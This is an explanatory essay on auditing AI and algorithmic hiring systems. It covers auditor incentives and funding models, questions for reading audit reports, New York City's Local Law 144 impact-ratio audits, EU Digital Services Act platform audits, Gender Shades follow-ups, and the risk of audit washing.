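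OpenAI favours a federal approach, and Constantin reports that Altman argued in September for a national framework built on safety cases. According to Faisal, the company has resisted publicly led oversight and proposes outside assessors instead, arguing that the US government currently lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. A safety case usefully makes a developer state its claims, assumptions and remaining risks in one place. But the developer writes it, so if auditors can only test the claims in the document, the developer sets the scope of the audit. A law based on safety cases would therefore need to let auditors add claims that the developer preferred not to make. OpenAI's argument about expertise also weakens each time a developer disputes how much access its chosen assessors should have.

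### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

In most audits the auditee pays, which gives the auditor a financial reason to soften its findings. Suppose an audit firm charges a vendor $50,000 a year, and the vendor renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report but 40% of the time after a damaging one. Publishing a damaging report then costs the firm an average of $25,000 in next year's fees. If a softened report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure costs the firm $500,000 in lost business, softening costs an average of $10,000. The firm is therefore $15,000 better off, on average, if it softens the report. This incentive can affect audits even when the firm's staff aren't corrupt, if they give the client the benefit of the doubt a little more often each year.

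A fee that does not depend on the result is necessary, and OpenAI has promised its outside testers this since at least 2025. But it does not change this calculation, because the fee in the example already works this way and the pressure comes from the renewal.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers supply access and free use of their models. Transluce has similar terms for its pilot. But access is itself valuable to a research group, and a developer can decline to renew it, just as it can with a paid contract. Auditors that charge no fees also need another source of money for salaries, and Bak-Coleman objects that many evaluators depend on foundations whose donors are invested in AI. These donors have a weaker influence than a client, because a donor with shares in several developers has no obvious reason to protect one of them, but their funding might discourage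 findings that are bad for the whole industry.

There are other ways to pay:

- **The relying parties pay.** If 100 customers each put in $500, they could hire the vendor's auditor themselves, and the auditor's next contract would depend on being useful to them. Each customer would be tempted to let the other 99 pay, so an insurer or trade association would probably have to collect the money.
- **A common fund pays.** Every vendor contributes according to its sales, and the fund's managers assign the auditors. A damaging report no longer affects renewal. The managers have to know which auditors are competent, and vendors will lobby them.
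- **The government pays.** This works for inspectors in other industries. US law forbids slaughtering animals for food without a federal inspector present, and the nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at each plant. Those inspectors don't need the plant to invite them back. They do need a legislature to fund them, and a government may struggle to hire people whom AI developers can pay far more.

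A common fund seems best for something like hiring software, which has many vendors and fairly routine audits. It suits the leading AI developers less well because there are only a few of them, so each would supply a large share of the money and know whom to lobby. For them, a mixture of public money and long fixed terms looks more promising. If a developer had to host an assessor for three years and could end the arrangement early only for a breach of security, the assessor could publish a critical report in the first year without losing the remaining two years. Staff who stay that long can grow close to the people they examine, so colleagues who aren't embedded should review the findings, as Charnock et al. suggest.

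An overseer of auditors would raise the chance of exposure, the other half of the calculation. Accounting in the United States has one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Suppose an overseer repeated one in ten audits of hiring software and caught half of the softened reports it looked at. The chance of exposure would rise from 2% to about 7%, and the average cost of softening a report from $10,000 to $35,000, more than the firm stands to gain. The overseer wouldn't need to check most audits or catch every softened report. But it would have to be separate from the business of selling audits, which rules out an arrangement like AIUC's, where the company that accredits the auditors also issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

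An overseer would also need to see the auditor's working papers, including the test applications, the scores and the passages the vendor asked the auditor to remove. Those papers contain the vendor's secrets, and a standard confidentiality clause would stop the auditor from handing them over. The hiring company can't create an overseer by itself, but it can ask for a clause that lets a second auditor read the first one's papers under the same duty of confidentiality.

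## Reading an audit report and checking what audits have changed

Few people who rely on an audit see the auditor's working papers. They get a report, often only a summary, and have to decide how far to trust it. Suppose the hiring company receives two pages about its screening model under the heading "No evidence of bias against women". The auditor could have written that after months of careful testing or after a single afternoon of work in a spreadsheet.

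### Seven questions for a finished report

1. What exact claim did the auditor test? The heading is often broader than the test. Here the auditor compared the pass rates of men and women over one quarter, which is no evidence about older applicants. "No evidence of bias" is also weaker than "evidence of no bias", because an auditor who barely looked could truthfully write it.
2. Which system did the auditor examine? The report should identify the model's version, the cut-off and the period the data comes from. If the company can't match these to the system it runs, the finding may be about something else.
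3. What access did the auditor get, and what did the vendor refuse? A long list of documents proves little. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents is as useless as access to none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards provide. When a report doesn't mention access at all, the reader should treat any claim that depended on it as untested.
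4. How often would the method miss a real fault, or report one that isn't there? Suppose the model's true pass rates are 40% for men and 32% for women. With 200 applicants of each sex, a standard significance test would miss that gap about six times in ten.
5. What ties does the auditor have to the vendor? The reader needs to know who chose and paid the auditor, and how much of the firm's income comes from this client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where a client threatens its independence. They also cite evidence from accounting that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.
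6. When does the finding lapse? A date is useful, but a list of changes that would end the finding is better. For the hiring model, the list would include retraining, a new cut-off, and a new underlying language model.
7. Who has to act on the findings, and by when? A recommendation addressed to nobody is easy to ignore.

The hiring company could then replace the heading with something like "From January to March, version 4.1 with a cut-off of 60 passed women at 0.83 times the rate of men, among 2,000 applicants who stated their sex." This is less reassuring, but the company can check it against its own records and see what it still has to test.

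Brundage and colleagues would go further on the sixth question and have findings expire automatically once their assumptions fail. Auditors would review slow-changing things such as company policy every year or half-year, examine each major release as it happens, and monitor day-to-day behaviour by computer. Vadlamani and colleagues also see auditing as continuous measurement of the risk that a system breaks its limits. In practice, it is difficult to decide which changes should end a finding. If every small software update did, customers would soon ignore the notices.

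### Four ways a true finding can mislead

Even a report that answers all seven questions well can mislead a reader who applies it to more than the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from evidence about a part. They describe four ways it can happen in an audit of a leading AI developer, and each could also happen in an audit of the hiring vendor.

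*Portfolio blindness* occurs when the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and the reader assumes the others are similar. The vendor's model for office jobs might treat men and women alike, while its model for warehouse jobs, which scores far more people, does not.

*Configuration drift* is a change in the settings around a model after the audit. In the earlier example, the ratio was 0.83 at a cut-off of 60. Suppose the company then raises the cut-off to 75 because it has too many candidates. Now 100 of the 1,000 men and 70 of the 1,000 women pass, so the ratio falls to 0.70 even though the model is the same.

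A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts has passed a separate test, a problem Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety and security*. Suppose a filter for incomplete applications passes 80% of men and 68% of women, and the model then passes 40% of the remaining men and 34% of the remaining women. At each stage, the women's pass rate is 0.85 times the men's, which the four-fifths rule would not flag. Together, the two stages pass 32% of men and 23% of women, a ratio of 0.72, which the rule would flag.

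*Boundary mismatch in security* occurs when an auditor tests a well-defended way into a system but not a weak one. The vendor's customer login might withstand every attack, while the model and 200,000 old applications are on a server from which any employee can copy them. A thief could use the stolen model to find wording that earns a high score.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole. That is right for a developer whose internal models could do serious harm, but a small hiring vendor may not be able to afford it. They also ask auditors to state the assumptions under which the audited part represents the whole, which takes little work. For example, a customer who reads "we assume that the filter has no effect on the ratio" knows to check whether the filter changes the ratio.

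### New York's impact ratio and what it leaves out

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a good test of these questions because it has produced many published audits of one kind of system. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = rate for a group / rate for the group with the highest rate

For a tool that selects people, the rate is the share of a group that advances. For a tool that scores people, it is the share that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

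Using the median can hide a disparity between groups at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose the median score is 52, and 510 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women score above it. The published ratio would be 0.96. If the company rejects everyone below 60, and 300 men and 200 women reach that score, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.67.

Applicants who don't state their sex or race create more uncertainty. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers imagined that all x of the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a people in that group applied and s of them passed, the group's true pass rate lies between two limits:

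s / (a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women pass, and another 200 applicants don't state their sex. The published ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's, which excludes those 200, is 25% to 30%, or 0.83. If all 200 were women whom the model rejected, the women's rate would be 250/1,200, or 21%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 200 were women who passed, the women's rate would be 450/1,200, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 1.25.

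Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which they accept is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is still high enough that a reader should ask how many applicants the auditor left out.

Some audits used data that was almost worthless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Employers can also rely on data that a vendor has pooled from many customers, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur point out that employers are also allowed to leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission.

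| Question | What a reader usually finds in a Local Law 144 report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Impact ratios by sex and race; nothing about age or disability |
| System and version | The tool's name, but often no way to tell whether it has changed since the last audit |
| Access | Often unclear, because the city's rules leave the method of access to the auditor |
| Method and error rates | Ratios without the range that missing data allows |
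| Auditor's ties | An auditor with no financial stake in the result, but hired by the employer |
| When it lapses | After one year, even if the tool changes sooner |
| Who must act | The employer must publish; nobody has to correct a low ratio |

### Who posted an audit, and who checked

In late 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about a hiring tool, counted after the researchers verified the results. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

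These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The hiring company would be covered because a score below 60 normally decides the outcome. If it told recruiters to give the score and the CV equal weight, it could argue that the same model was no longer covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

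Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. This could mean that the tools were fair or that employers withheld bad results. Several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. Posting a bad result gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost an employer more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

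Results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference between the two studies is smaller than it seems, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough for it to count in the second study. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

Somebody with legal powers has to find the employers that fail to post a required audit. New York City gave that job to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the Comptroller's findings, published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential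 problems at the same companies. City staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department also waited for complaints, though applicants seldom know that software has scored them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

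Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But even under stricter enforcement, an employer could comply by publishing a complete report on time that showed a ratio of 0.5. Stricter enforcement also wouldn't widen the law's scope, which the Center for Democracy and Technology considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

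### The yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more of the largest platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, they must have a yearly audit of their compliance with the law's duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", recommend fixes and a timetable if the opinion isn't "positive", and explain anything it could not audit. The company then has a month to respond to any recommendations by adopting an implementation report, which sets out its fixes and justifies any recommendation it rejects.

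Platforms choose and hire their own auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X changed its auditor after the first round. A platform can have good reasons to switch, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was looking for a more lenient firm.

Most audit opinions have nevertheless been negative. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that in 2024 every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult video site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

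A platform can receive a negative overall opinion for failing a single duty. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, calculates that 6% of opinions on individual duties in the second round were negative, down from 11% in the first. If an audit covered 40 duties and a platform had an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would pass them all only about 8% of the time. A reader therefore learns little from the overall opinion and needs to check which duties the platform failed.

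Even the individual opinions are hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found inconsistent methods and weak testing of the platforms' algorithms in audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors checked the platforms' transparency data.

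A platform can pass an audit even when the problem behind the rule is widespread. Under the DSA, platforms must offer influencers a way to declare advertising, but influencers can ignore it. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on eight platforms and found that auditors had judged all of them compliant with this duty, although the auditors understood it differently and tested it with different rigour. When the European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers for a study published in February 2024, only one in five consistently disclosed their advertising. A "compliant" opinion on this duty therefore doesn't mean that users can recognise the advertisements.

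Auditors often give no opinion on the most disputed questions, which leaves nothing to compare with the Commission's findings. KPMG found that in the first round, auditors declined to give an opinion on some duties for every platform under a Commission investigation, and on two platforms as a whole. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data, a question it had been investigating since 2024.

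An auditor can reasonably avoid prejudging a regulator's decision, but during an investigation the auditor can still test whether a data interface works and publish the result without drawing a legal conclusion. If auditors regularly leave out whatever the Commission is investigating, their reports will be least informative about the suspected breaches that most need checking. The reports are still useful for the many duties that the Commission has no time to examine.

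### Whether audits lead to repairs

The classic evidence that an audit can lead to repairs comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared the errors by gender and skin type. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies the first audit hadn't named, and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

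| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit too, but in 2018 they still made more errors on this group than any of the named companies.

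This suggests that public naming made a difference, but doesn't prove it. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved from an even worse start. The named companies might have already planned their updates, or tuned their products to this kind of photograph. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner during emissions tests, as an example of how companies can engineer a good result. The follow-up does show that the errors could be fixed within about a year, so a company could no longer call them an unavoidable limit of the technology.

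Most audits have less effect than *Gender Shades*. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, consultants and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. *Gender Shades* had advantages that many audits lack. It named the products, used a test that others could repeat, and identified a fault the companies could fix without giving up the product.

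Some employers responded to Local Law 144 by removing their hiring tools instead of improving them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that employers had begun avoiding automated tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly recruiters treat them without the tools, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that. Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 with one from 2024, but they couldn't tell whether changes in the ratios came from better tools, because the reports often didn't show whether a tool had changed.

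The fall in negative opinions under the DSA is similarly hard to interpret. Platforms are legally obliged to act on recommendations after an audit that isn't positive, so some of the improvement is probably real. But four platforms joined in the second round, and some auditors may have become more lenient. To separate these explanations, a reader could check whether the second auditor repeated the test for each duty that the platform failed in the first report.

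Stronger evidence about which audits bring change comes from pollution control. Duflo and others (2013), cited by Wright and colleagues, ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

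Pollution readings are easier to recheck than an AI system, and the regulator in Gujarat could punish plants that broke the limit. Still, the Gujarat case is a good reason to expect that changing who selects and pays AI auditors would do more than giving them a longer checklist.

### Whether audits lend false credibility

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a system look better than the evidence justifies. They argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because people who trust it stop looking for problems. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit used only test data. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but didn't publish the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor used the word "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the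 vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Whether this does harm depends on what readers would otherwise have done. Suppose 30 of 100 hiring tools discriminate. A customer who tests the tools passes all 70 fair ones and 9 unfair ones, while a lenient auditor passes all 70 fair ones and 24 unfair ones.

| What the customer relies on | Tools that pass | Unfair tools among them |
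|---|---|---|
| Its own trial | 79 | 9 (11%) |
| The lenient audit | 94 | 24 (26%) |
| Both, if their errors are independent | About 77 | About 7 (9%) |

Adding the lenient audit to a trial helps the customer slightly, but replacing the trial with the audit more than doubles the risk. A weak audit may therefore do no harm to a careful buyer who still runs a trial, but it could seriously harm a small employer that cancels its trial after seeing the word "passed".

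Defenders of audits can reply that the critics found these faults by reading published audits. Without Local Law 144, the vendor could have made the same boast, and outsiders would have had far less to check it against. The DSA results are evidence that paying an auditor doesn't guarantee a clean report. An auditor can prevent much of the misunderstanding by stating the limits of the work in the report's first paragraph, including the assurance level and what the auditee refused to provide.

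These replies justify keeping and publishing audits, but they don't help an applicant whom a badly audited tool has already rejected. They also don't answer the more serious version of the objection, that lawmakers can require audits instead of requiring fair treatment. New York's lawmakers could say they had acted on biased hiring software without requiring anyone to make it less biased. Other discrimination laws still apply, but applicants have to discover the bias and sue.

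Lawmakers who want employers to publish honest audits and also fix their tools face a conflict. An employer that has to publish a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who sues it, so it has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. But if lawmakers barred the use of published audits in court, an employer could post the same ratio each year and change nothing. A time-limited protection might work better. Nobody could use the audit against the employer for 90 days after publication, provided that it corrected the tool or stopped using it by the end of that period. Applicants the tool had already rejected could still sue using other evidence.
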